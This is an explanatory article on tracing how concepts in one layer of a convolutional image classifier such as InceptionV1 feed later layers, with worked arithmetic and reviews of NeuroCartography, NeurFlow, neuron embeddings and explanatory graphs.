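# Tracing how concepts in one layer of a convolutional network feed concepts in later layers

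## How one layer of a convolutional network feeds the next

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that works in layers. Each layer receives grids of numbers from the layer before it and computes new grids from them. In an image classifier, the final layer turns the last grids into a score for each class, such as "beagle" or "sports car". Training on labelled photographs sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer does its calculations.

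In a trained classifier, parts of the early layers often respond to edges, colours and curves, while parts of the later layers often respond to things like floppy ears and wheels. The visual property that a part responds to is its concept. Tracing a concept means working out which later concepts it helps produce, or which earlier ones help produce it.

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) present an interactive system for exploring a classifier called InceptionV1. They found a group of neurons for "dog face" in one of its middle layers, activated the group artificially, and followed the effect into later layers. There they found groups for more specific concepts, such as "furry dog face", and also one for "bear face". How well an arrow from "dog face" to "furry dog face" describes what the first group causes depends on the arithmetic between the layers and on how reliable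 the two labels are.

### The arithmetic between two layers

A layer consists of neurons. Park and colleagues use "neuron" and "channel" as two words for the same thing, a detector that the layer applies at every position of the image. For one image a neuron therefore produces a whole grid of values, one per position. This grid is its activation map, and high values in it mark the places where the neuron has responded to something. (Usage varies. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, keeps "neuron" for a single position and calls the whole map a channel.)

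What a neuron responds to depends on its kernel, a small block of weights. The kernel has one slice for every neuron in the layer before, and each slice is a little grid, say 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. To find the neuron's value at one position, the network lays each slice over the matching activation map at that position, multiplies every weight by the value underneath it, and adds up the products from all the slices. It then adds a constant, the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, for neuron $j$ at position $p$:

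$$a_j(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j+\sum_i\sum_d w_{ij}(d)\,a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the neurons of the earlier layer, $d$ over the offsets that the kernel covers, $w_{ij}(d)$ is the weight at offset $d$ in the slice from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the step that turns negative numbers into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. The formula assumes that the kernel moves one position at a time. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a textbook chapter, explains, handling many input neurons takes nothing more than doing the one-neuron calculation for each and summing. (Strictly, according to the same textbook's *Convolutions for Images*, the operation is a cross-correlation. The name "convolution" has stuck anyway.)

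An example with two input neurons, A and B, and 2-by-2 slices is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that a corner of each activation map looks like this:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\2&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and that the output neuron has a bias of −1 and these two kernel slices:

$$w_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad w_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

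When the slices cover the two left-hand columns, A contributes 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 5 and B contributes 0·0 + 1·(−2) + 1·(−1) + 0·0 = −3. Adding the bias gives 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. One step to the right, A contributes 3 and B contributes −4. With the bias, the total is −2, so ReLU outputs 0.

Weights can be positive or negative, so an active input neuron can raise or lower a later neuron's activation. At the second position in this example, A contributed 3 to a neuron whose output was zero, so the output map alone doesn't show A's contribution. Such zeros are common in real networks. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, reports that these neurons are active at only 10% of positions.

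The position of a weight within its slice also matters. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting neuron with positive weights for car windows at the top of its input area and for wheels at the bottom. The same features upside down would produce a different total. A trace that records only "wheel feeds car" omits this layout.

### InceptionV1, the usual test subject

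Much of the research on tracing concepts uses GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* and most later work calls InceptionV1. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that it won the classification task in the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. The training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog, so dogs appear often in this literature. Park and colleagues give the network's top-5 accuracy as 89.5%, meaning that the right class is among its five highest-scoring classes for 89.5% of images.

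The network has a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine modules, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks the resulting maps. In mixed4c, which contains the dog-face group, the branches supply 128, 256, 64 and 64 neurons, 512 in all. Researchers usually treat the nine stacked outputs as the main layers. A name such as mixed4c-342 means neuron 342 in mixed4c. A suffix such as "_3x3" or "_5x5" marks an intermediate layer inside a module.

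These intermediate layers complicate the formula a little. The module has a 1×1 convolution before each 3×3 or 5×5 convolution to reduce the number of maps. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, it reduces 512 incoming neurons to 24. As a result, no single 5×5 kernel slice connects a mixed4b neuron to a mixed4c neuron. Olah and colleagues construct one by multiplying the two sets of weights together, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU in between.

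Max-pooling layers before mixed3a, mixed4a and mixed5a shrink the maps. Each layer keeps the largest value in every 3-by-3 window and moves the window two positions at a time, so a 28×28 map becomes 14×14. Pooling has no weights and handles each neuron's map separately, so it does not combine concepts, though it blurs where in the image they were.

Kernels and pooling together determine the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one value in a map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of $L$ layers with kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$ (a stride is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step):

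$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Because the formula multiplies strides, a pooling layer that doubles the stride makes every later kernel reach twice as far across the original image. In a network with parallel branches, the path with the largest receptive field determines the reported size. The last column below shows the formula's results for the kernel sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues published.

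| Module | Activation map | Neurons | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 587 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 |

The input image is 224 pixels across. A mixed3a neuron cannot respond to a dog's face that fills half the picture, because each value in its map depends on a smaller part of the image. The gallery in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* is consistent with this, showing small local textures in mixed3a and mixed3b. From mixed4b onwards, the theoretical receptive field is wider than the image, but the neurons effectively use less of it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep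 Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence on a value falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. Araujo, Norris and Sim explain that pixels near the centre have more paths through which to affect the value.

The table also shows how large the task is. The nine modules have 5,488 neurons in total, and between mixed4b and mixed4c alone there are 512 × 512, or about 262,000, pairs of neurons that might be related.

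### How a neuron gets its label

A person decides to call a neuron a dog-face neuron, usually after looking at the images that activate it most, since the weights contain no such label. Park and colleagues run all 1.2 million ImageNet images through the network, record the highest value in the neuron's activation map for each one, and keep the 200 images with the highest values. Someone then looks at patches cropped from such images and writes down what they have in common. Because the ranking uses the map's maximum, a strong response at one spot is enough to put an image on the list, whatever else the image shows.

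Two hundred images out of 1.2 million is one in 6,000. The label describes the neuron's strongest activations and is a guess about the rest, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. For example, *Feature Visualization* started from random noise and adjusted an image step by step to activate neuron 143 of mixed4a more strongly, and the result looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When it generated several different images, some had no eyes. Fur texture was the better description, and real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

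Researchers disagree about how often such labels are right. Olah and colleagues believe that most neurons (or combinations of neurons) are understandable, but report that many others are deeply skeptical. They think part of the problem is that people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates strongly with the object. This distinction matters for an arrow from "dog face" to "furry dog face", because if the first neuron group really responds to fur, the connection is much less interesting.

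Better evidence for a neuron's label takes more work to gather. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that certain neurons in mixed3b detect curves. They examined top images and optimised images, drew synthetic curves and checked the response, and rotated photographs until one neuron's activation faded and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They read the incoming weights to see how the network assembles a curve, and checked whether later neurons use the detectors for things that contain curves, such as circles. Finally, they set the weights by hand, based on their understanding, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They say even this evidence doesn't rule out some rare second stimulus. Few labels in a traced cascade have been tested nearly this thoroughly, and some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated concepts and so have no single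 correct label. A concept may also not belong to any one neuron; Dive into Deep Learning cautions that a direction across many channels, rather than a single channel, may detect an edge.

*Feature Visualization* credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the idea of optimising an image to activate a neuron in 2009. *Summit* (2019) aimed to show how low-level concepts combine into high-level ones by connecting neurons across a whole network in one graph, with edges for their influence on each other. In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that researchers could read such combinations directly from the weights, and in 2021 Park and colleagues moved from single neurons to groups. Gorton (2024) returned to InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time.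 Gorton found that at least some neurons that had made no sense before contribute to interpretable features.

### Co-occurrence, connection and cause

Suppose the labels are right, and "dog face" in mixed4c and "furry dog face" in mixed4e are strongly active for the same photographs. They could co-occur this way even if neither affected the other. The clearest cases are within a single layer. Park and colleagues expect neurons for cars and neurons for roads to share many top images, because cars and roads often appear in the same photographs. If both are in mixed4c, neither can influence the other, since a layer's output goes only to later layers. Their correlation comes from cars and roads appearing together, or from some earlier neuron that feeds both.

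Neurons in different layers are connected by weights, which one can inspect without showing the network any images. A strong connection between two neurons does not imply that they are often active together, or vice versa. In the part of InceptionV1 that handles dog heads, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, with negative weights between them. Those neurons are strongly connected even though one would expect them not to be active together. A large positive weight may also matter very little in practice if the input neuron is rarely active on real images, because the contribution is the weight times the activation.

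The causal question is what would change in the later neuron if someone changed the earlier one. This is separate from whether the two are connected, as the worked example shows. At the second position, A has positive weights and contributes 3, yet setting A to zero leaves the output at 0. Setting B to zero there raises the output from 0 to 2. At the first position, setting A to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The weights are the same in every case, and only the surrounding activations differ. So "A causes the output neuron to activate" is true at the first position and false at the second. Over several layers, with hundreds of inputs and many routes from one concept to another, nobody can settle such a claim by looking at a single kernel slice.

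NeuroCartography measures each relation differently. It places neurons near each other on a map when the same images activate them most strongly. It draws edges between layers by multiplying activations by kernel slices. In its concept cascade mode, the user activates a group of neurons and the system computes the resulting activations in later layers. A pair of groups can score high on one measure and low on another.

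## Grouping neurons that detect the same concept

Neurons 460 and 483 in mixed4c both respond to dog faces. When the network processes a photograph of a dog, their activation maps have high values in much the same places, so someone labeling the layer one neuron at a time would give both the same label. Such duplication is common, and researchers use it to compress networks by removing neurons that look redundant while keeping the network accurate.

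A later neuron adds up the contributions of neurons 460 and 483, so a trace that starts from only one of them misses part of what "dog face" contributes. Ablation can also mislead, because removing one neuron may change little while the other is still active. Park and colleagues therefore group the neurons in each layer before drawing any arrows. They put two neurons in the same group if the same images activate both most strongly and if both are active in the same places within those images. Their system checks these two conditions in separate stages.

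Each group contains neurons from only one layer. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents a different tool for explaining classifiers, calls the resulting concepts layer-dependent. If a person labels one group in mixed4c and another in mixed4d "dog face", the clustering doesn't establish that the two groups detect the same thing.

### Stage one: the same top images

Let $X_i$ be the set of neuron $i$'s 200 top images. Stage one measures how similar two neurons are by the Jaccard similarity of their sets, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

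$$\mathrm{SimTopImgs}(i,j)=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

The result is 0 if the neurons share no top images and 1 if they share all of them. In between, it is lower than the fraction of images they share. If two neurons each have 200 top images and share 100 of them, their similarity is 100/300, or about 0.33.

The work of calculating this for every pair of neurons grows with the square of the layer's size. Park and colleagues avoid that with two data-mining techniques, Min-Hashing and locality-sensitive hashing. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* opens with a typical use for them, finding near-duplicate web pages.

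Min-Hashing turns a set into one number. Given a random ordering of all 1.2 million images, a neuron's min-hash is the position of the first image that is one of the neuron's top images. The probability that two neurons have the same min-hash equals the Jaccard similarity of their sets (Schönhuth, 2023, *Finding Similar Items II*). For example, one neuron's top images might be a, b, c and d, and another's c, d, e and f. Each of these six images is equally likely to come first in the random order, and the min-hashes agree only if c or d does. The probability of agreement is therefore 2/6, which is also the Jaccard similarity, since the neurons share two of the six images.

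One min-hash is weak evidence that two neurons are similar, so the system computes thousands, each from a new random order. Locality-sensitive hashing then uses them to find similar neurons without comparing every pair. It divides each neuron's min-hashes into $b$ bands of $r$ values. Within a band, neurons go into the same bucket only if all $r$ of their values match. Two neurons that share a bucket in at least one band end up in the same group.

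The probability of that follows in three steps. If the neurons' similarity is $s$, all $r$ values in a given band match with probability $s^r$. The band fails to match with probability $1-s^r$, and all $b$ bands fail with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. So the probability that the neurons share at least one bucket is

$$P(s)=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

This is an S-shaped curve in $s$, which Leskovec (2025) uses in his course slides to explain how the bands create a threshold. Almost no pairs match below a certain similarity, and almost all match above it. The curve rises steeply near $(1/b)^{1/r}$, so the choice of $b$ and $r$ determines how similar two neurons must be to match.

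For stage one, Park and colleagues use $r=3$ and $b=2{,}000$, which means 6,000 min-hashes per neuron and a very permissive threshold of about 0.08. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.05 share about 19 of their 200 top images and have a 22% chance of being grouped together. At a similarity of 0.1, they share about 36 images and the chance is 86%. Even 19 shared images is far more than chance would produce, since two sets of 200 images drawn at random from 1.2 million would share 0.03 images on average. The neurons in a stage-one group therefore do have something in common, though it may only be that their concepts appear in the same photographs, as cars and roads do.

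For a network as small as InceptionV1, hashing may not save any work at this stage. A layer of 512 neurons has about 131,000 pairs, and comparing two lists of 200 images takes roughly 200 look-ups, so an exact calculation needs about 26 million look-ups. Computing 6,000 min-hashes over 200 images for each of 512 neurons takes about 614 million hash evaluations. On this rough count, hashing takes less work only in layers with more than about 12,000 neurons. In any case, Park and colleagues report that they spent most of the computing time running every image through the network to get the activation maps, which they did twice, taking about five hours each time. Someone repeating the method on a similar network could calculate the similarities exactly and avoid randomness in the grouping.

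### Stage two: active in the same places

The second stage separates cars from roads by looking at where in the image each neuron is active. For an image $\mathbf{x}$, it turns neuron $i$'s activation map $Z_i(\mathbf{x})$ into a grid of true and false values, $Q_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is true wherever the activation is above zero. The similarity of two neurons on that image is again a Jaccard similarity, this time of positions:

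$$\mathrm{SimActMap}(i,j)=\frac{\mathrm{numTrue}(Q_i(\mathbf{x})\land Q_j(\mathbf{x}))}{\mathrm{numTrue}(Q_i(\mathbf{x})\lor Q_j(\mathbf{x}))}$$

The numerator counts the positions where both neurons are active, and the denominator counts those where at least one is. If neither is active anywhere, the similarity is defined as 0. In the worked convolution, for example, map A is active at five of the six positions and map B at four. Both are active at three positions, and at least one is active at all six, so their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5.

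The system makes this comparison only within a stage-one group. It samples up to 100 images from the members' combined top images, since most neurons are inactive on most photographs and comparing two blank maps is pointless. It then applies Min-Hashing and locality-sensitive hashing again, with positions in place of images and with $r=15$ and $b=20$. These settings are far stricter than those of stage one:

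| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match, stage one | Chance of a match on one image, stage two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A and B, with a similarity of 0.5, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of matching. But two neurons need to match on only one of the sampled images, so their chance of matching grows with each image added. A pair whose similarity is 0.6 on all 100 images has just under a 1% chance of matching on any one of them. If the system draws new random orders for each image, the pair's chance of at least one match over the whole sample rises to about 61%. The effective threshold is therefore lower than the table suggests. This may not matter much in practice, because Park and colleagues varied the sample between 50 and 200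 images and saw little change in their groups. They chose both values of $r$ partly by checking whether the example patches in each group looked coherent.

When Park and colleagues ran their clustering, stage one grouped curve detectors together even though each responds to a different orientation, and stage two separated them. Stage one probably grouped them because a photograph of a plate or a wheel contains curves of every orientation, so it can be a top image for all of the detectors at once. But the detector for the top of the rim and the detector for its left side are active at different positions, so their maps barely overlap. Separating the detectors is useful for tracing because a later neuron that detects circles needs each orientation in a different place, and a single "curve" group would hide that.

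Comparing positions can't separate every pair of concepts. A neuron for dog faces and a neuron for dog fur may well both be active over the dog's head in the same photograph. Stage one would pass them because they share top images, and stage two could pass them too because it compares only positions. The whole map in mixed4c is 14 by 14 positions, which leaves little room for fine differences. The clustering therefore can't settle the earlier doubt about "dog face" and "furry dog face".

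Another problem with the cut at zero is that it counts a faint activation as much as a strong one, although its purpose is to keep the highly active parts of the map. This does little harm with neurons that are active at few positions. But if two neurons are each active at 95% of positions, their similarity is at least 0.9, and the system will almost certainly group them regardless of what they respond to. A higher cut, set separately for each neuron, would avoid this.

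Groups can also grow by chaining. Park and colleagues state their rule for pairs of neurons, which belong together if they share a bucket. If each neuron can have only one group, a neuron that matches two others puts them in the same group, even if those two have nothing in common. A polysemantic neuron could easily link unrelated neurons this way. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so it might match a cat neuron on one image and a car neuron on another. It is unknown whether any of the published groups formed this way, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot split such a neuron into its separate concepts and assign each one to the group where it belongs.

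### Whether people recognise the groups

To find out whether the groups make sense to people, Park and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each task showed example patches for six neurons. In most tasks, five of the neurons came from one group and the sixth was drawn at random from the rest of the network. In the others, all six were random. Participants knew that a task might contain a group of three to five related neurons or none at all. They selected the neurons they thought belonged together and gave any group they found a short label.

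Of the 99 sets of six, 43% used groups from the clustering, 43% used groups the researchers picked by hand, and 14% were the random sets. In all, 244 workers made 3,374 judgements.

| Source of the set | False-positive rate | AUC | Agreement between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 30.6% ± 3.1 | – | – |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| Picked by hand | 6.1% ± 1.2 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |

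The false-positive rate is how often people included a neuron that did not belong. The 30.6% rate for random sets shows how readily people see a common theme in patches that have none, which is a reason to be cautious about any labels in this field. The rate was much lower for the system's groups, but still about twice the rate for the hand-picked groups.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes into account that some people are stricter than others. Each neuron's score is the share of participants who included it after deciding that the set contained a group. The AUC is the probability that a real member has a higher score than an intruder, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC intervals for the two kinds of group overlap.

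For the last column, the researchers used a language model to measure how similar in meaning the participants' labels for the same set were, so that "dots" and "round objects" would count as similar. For comparison, labels from different sets had an average similarity of 0.30. People who looked at the same set therefore tended to describe it in related terms, though their wording varied.

The test was fairly easy because the intruder could come from anywhere in the network, so it could be an edge detector among dog-face detectors. A harder test would have drawn the intruder from the same layer, or better still from the neurons that passed stage one but failed stage two, such as a road neuron among car neurons. That would have shown whether the second stage separates concepts as people do.

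The study also tested only groups, not cascades. Participants did not judge whether "dog face" leads to "furry dog face", and their agreement about what a group detects is not evidence of what it affects. Park and colleagues suggest checking the groups further by removing neurons and measuring how the network's accuracy changes. If the neurons in a group are redundant, removing one should reduce accuracy only slightly.

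### Letting one neuron belong to several groups

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) allows groups to overlap. It first divides the image patches that activate each neuron into sets, then groups the neurons, so a neuron that responds to two concepts can join a group for each.

The NeurFlow system works on one class at a time. It cuts images that the network assigns to that class into about 2,500 patches, at full, half and quarter size. The 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly make up that neuron's concept. NeurFlow leaves most neurons out of the grouping. It works backwards from the class score and, for each neuron, keeps only the 16 neurons in the previous layer that matter most to it, according to an attribution score.

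The grouping has two rounds. In the first, the system describes each of a neuron's 50 patches with a list that has one number for every neuron in a layer. Each number is the average of the corresponding neuron's activation map for the patch. The layer responds similarly to patches with similar lists. The system then groups the patches by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. Cao and colleagues call the resulting clusters semantic groups. The system tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when patches are close to their own cluster and far from the others.

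In the second round, the system averages the lists within each semantic group. For semantic group $u$ of neuron $i$, with patches $V_{i,u}$, this gives

$$\vec r_{i,u}=\frac{1}{|V_{i,u}|}\sum_{v\in V_{i,u}}\mathrm{mean}(\phi(v))$$

where $\phi(v)$ stands for the layer's activation maps for patch $v$, and the mean is over positions. It then clusters these averages from all the neurons together. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if each has a semantic group in the same cluster.

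Suppose the class is "tabby cat" and one neuron's top patches include both cat faces and cat legs. The first round of clustering separates the face patches from the leg patches. In the second round, the face patches may cluster with those of a neuron that responds only to cat faces, and the leg patches with those of a neuron that responds only to cat legs. The first neuron then belongs to two groups, and the other two neurons remain in separate groups. In NeuroCartography's clustering, the first neuron could have caused the other two to be grouped together.

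NeurFlow works class by class, so it separates only the concepts that a neuron responds to within one class. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and cat legs also responds to the fronts of cars, but few photographs of tabby cats contain cars, so NeurFlow's patches for that class would rarely show this third concept. Yet polysemantic neurons are puzzling in large part because they respond to things from very different classes.

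The opposite risk is splitting too much. The published algorithm starts its search at two clusters, so every neuron gets at least two semantic groups, even if it responds to a single thing. This will often be harmless, because the second round can put the two halves back into one cluster. When it doesn't, the neuron appears to have two concepts because of how the search is set up. A score for whether a neuron needs splitting would help. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers a polysemanticity score that rises as subsets of a neuron's example images diverge in semantic direction.

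Park's team asked people to judge its groups. Cao and colleagues rely mainly on experiments that mask neurons instead, but they make a bolder claim about what groups are. Park and colleagues use groups to summarise a network for a human reader, whereas Cao and colleagues hypothesise that the network itself uses groups, because a single polysemantic neuron can't reliably indicate whether a concept is present.

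Their measure of how strongly a group $G$ responds to a patch $v$ reflects this idea. It divides each neuron's activation $\phi_s(v)$ by the highest value that neuron reaches on any patch, and takes the geometric mean:

$$M(v,G)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s\in G}\log\frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max\phi_s}\Big)$$

A group might have two neurons, one that responds to cat faces and one that responds to both cat faces and cat legs. If a cat's face brings both neurons to 0.9 of their highest values, the group's score is 0.9. If a cat's leg brings the face-and-leg neuron to 0.9 but leaves the face neuron at 0.01, the score is about 0.09. The score therefore distinguishes the face from the leg, which the face-and-leg neuron can't do alone. Because a single low value can make the score misleadingly low, in practice Cao and colleagues calculate it from only the five neurons closest to the group's centre.

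A convolutional layer computes weighted sums, not geometric means, and two members of a group can have different or even opposite effects on a later neuron. But a layer can come close to requiring both members to be active. If a later neuron has a weight of 1 from each of the two cat neurons and a bias of −1, the face produces 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, while the leg produces 0.9 + 0.01 − 1 = −0.09, which ReLU turns into 0. Whether a trained network combines a group's members like this depends on its weights, and neither clustering method uses the weights leading out of a group to choose the group's members.

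## Linking concepts by co-activation

Clustering groups neurons within one layer. Following "dog face" into other layers requires links between them, and the simplest links connect neurons that are strongly active for the same images. Every neuron in the network has a list of top images from the same 1.2 million photographs, so one can compare an edge detector in mixed3a with a car detector in mixed5b as easily as two neurons in the same layer. Comparing activation maps directly would be harder, because a 28×28 map in mixed3b doesn't line up position by position with a 14×14 map in mixed4c.

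### NeuroCartography's neuron embedding

NeuroCartography bases its map of neurons on an embedding, which gives every neuron in the network a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts the vectors until neurons with related concepts have similar vectors.

To decide which neurons are related, the system takes one image at a time and lists every neuron for which that image ranks in the top 200. It then shuffles the list and pairs each neuron with the next one. Suppose a photograph is a top image for five neurons, and the shuffled order is fur, collar, dog face, grass, dog ear. This gives four pairs: fur–collar, collar–dog face, dog face–grass and grass–dog ear. The system skips the other six pairs for this image, including dog face–dog ear. In a list of $n$ neurons, any particular pair has a $2/n$ chance of being adjacent, so the more neurons an image strongly activates, the less it contributes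 on average to linking any one pair.

Because of this sampling, computation grows linearly with the number of neurons. Each neuron appears in 200 lists, so $N$ neurons make $200N$ entries, and a list of $n$ entries gives only $n-1$ pairs. For the 5,488 neurons in InceptionV1's nine main layers, that means fewer than 1.1 million pairs. Doubling the number of neurons would double this limit but roughly quadruple the number of possible pairs, which is already about 15 million.

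Park and colleagues expect the vectors to compensate for the skipped pairs. If dog face ends up near fur, and fur near dog ear, then dog face is also near dog ear. A polysemantic neuron can disrupt both this and the clustering by drawing unrelated neurons together.

The system learns the vectors by minimising this loss over the set $D$ of sampled pairs:

$$J=\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\Big(\ell(V_i\cdot V_j)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[\ell(-V_i\cdot V_m)+\ell(-V_j\cdot V_m)\big]\Big),\qquad \ell(x)=-\log\sigma(x)$$

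$V_i$ is the vector of neuron $i$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty $\ell(x)$ is therefore close to 0 when $x$ is large and positive, and grows as $x$ falls. The first term is small when the two vectors of a pair point the same way. With this term alone, the loss would keep falling if all the vectors grew in one direction, which would make the map useless. The second term prevents this by negative sampling. For each pair, the system draws $M=10$ neurons at random from the same layer, treats them as unrelated, and moves their vectors away from those of the pair.

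One update is easy to follow with two-number vectors and a single negative sample. Let "dog face" have the vector $V_i=(1,0)$, its partner "dog ear" $V_j=(0,1)$, and the random neuron, "wheel", $V_m=(1,0)$. The gradient for "dog face" is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial V_i}=-(1-\sigma(0))\,V_j+\sigma(1)\,V_m=-0.5\,(0,1)+0.73\,(1,0)=(0.73,-0.5)$$

The system moves the vector a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, "dog face" moves from (1, 0) to (0.93, 0.05), slightly closer to "dog ear" and slightly further from "wheel". Park and colleagues use a step size of 0.01 and go through the pairs 30 times. They then flatten the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

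A few neurons ended up far from all the others on the finished map, and their top images had watermarks in common. For one of them, mixed5b-337, the system lists mixed5b-86, mixed4c-342 and mixed4e-296 among the closest neighbours, and these are watermark neurons too. Park and colleagues explain that these neurons are isolated because a watermark can appear on almost any kind of image, such as one of a car, a dog or a pineapple. Watermark neurons therefore share top images with each other but have few in common with any neuron that responds to the content of the picture. This fits the loss, since negative sampling keeps pushing them away from the rest of their layer and few sampled pairs pull them back.

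The watermark neurons are in mixed4c, mixed4e and mixed5b, but the map doesn't show that each of these layers feeds the next. The loss treats a pair of neurons the same in either order, and the map would look the same if each layer detected watermarks from scratch. The watermark neurons' isolation on the map also doesn't mean that watermarks have no effect on the classification, because a neuron can be far from every dog neuron and still have a large weight into one.

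Using only top images is also a drawback for tracing because the embedding is likely to miss many of the links between simple concepts and the complex ones they help produce. Almost every photograph contains edges, and the 200 that activate an edge detector most strongly may well show fences or striped cloth. A dog-face neuron could depend on that edge detector for every dog it responds to without sharing any top images with it. Park and colleagues' study with Mechanical Turk workers tested their groups but not the map, so the evidence for the map is a handful of examples like the watermarks.

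### Explanatory graphs

The embedding ignores where in an image two neurons are active. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses position to link concepts in adjacent layers. The method starts with a network fine-tuned to recognise one category of animal from photographs cropped to the animal.

Each node of the graph is a "part pattern" rather than a whole neuron. One neuron may respond to both a horse's head and its neck, so the method splits it into several patterns, each of which should match one part. Zhang and colleagues set the number of patterns per neuron in advance. For VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, they use four layers and give each neuron 40 patterns in the lower two and 20 in the upper two.

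The method links each pattern to 15 patterns in the next graph layer up, chosen because they appear in the same photographs at a nearly constant offset. Suppose the method has found a head pattern at pixel (100, 80), and the ear is usually 15 pixels to the right of it and 20 pixels higher. The link then predicts an ear at (115, 60). An activation peak at (117, 62) fits this prediction well, while a peak on a fence post at the edge of the picture does not. The method combines the predictions from all 15 links:

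$$P(p\mid V)\propto\prod_{V'\in E_V}\mathcal N\big(p\mid p_{V'}+\mu_V-\mu_{V'},\,\sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/15}$$

$p$ is a position in the image, $E_V$ is the set of upper patterns linked to pattern $V$, $p_{V'}$ is where the method found upper pattern $V'$ in this photograph, and $\mu_V-\mu_{V'}$ is the usual offset between the two patterns. $\mathcal N$ is the normal distribution. The exponent 1/15 averages the predictions rather than counting them as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

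Learning starts at the top layer and works down. In each layer, the method assigns activation peaks to patterns, adjusts the patterns' usual positions, and chooses the best 15 links again. It repeats these steps 20 times. Peaks that fit no pattern go into a separate category for noise. The top layer has no layer above it, so its patterns depend on position within the cropped photograph.

Zhang and colleagues regard the lower patterns as components of the upper ones. The procedure partly guarantees this result, because it keeps a lower pattern only if its position relative to upper patterns is stable. It also does not use the kernel slices between the layers. A link from "ear" to "head" shows that the two stay a steady distance apart in photographs of horses, as they do on real horses, whether or not the network uses one to detect the other.

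In their main test, Zhang and colleagues measured whether a pattern stays on the same part of the animal. For photographs of birds, they measured the distances from the pattern's inferred position to the bird's head, back and tail, as fractions of the image diagonal. They then took the standard deviation of each distance over the pattern's 20 highest-scoring images and averaged the three. They call this average location instability, and lower is better. For comparison, they used the position where each original neuron was most active.

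| Network | Original neurons | Explanatory graph |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 |

In an image 224 pixels square, the VGG-16 figures correspond to about 44 pixels for the original neurons and 20 for the graph. This is a large improvement, but the test favours the graph, which uses the positions of upper patterns to help locate each pattern. It can therefore place a pattern roughly correctly on the bird even when the pattern's own neuron gives weak evidence. The original neurons don't have this positional information.

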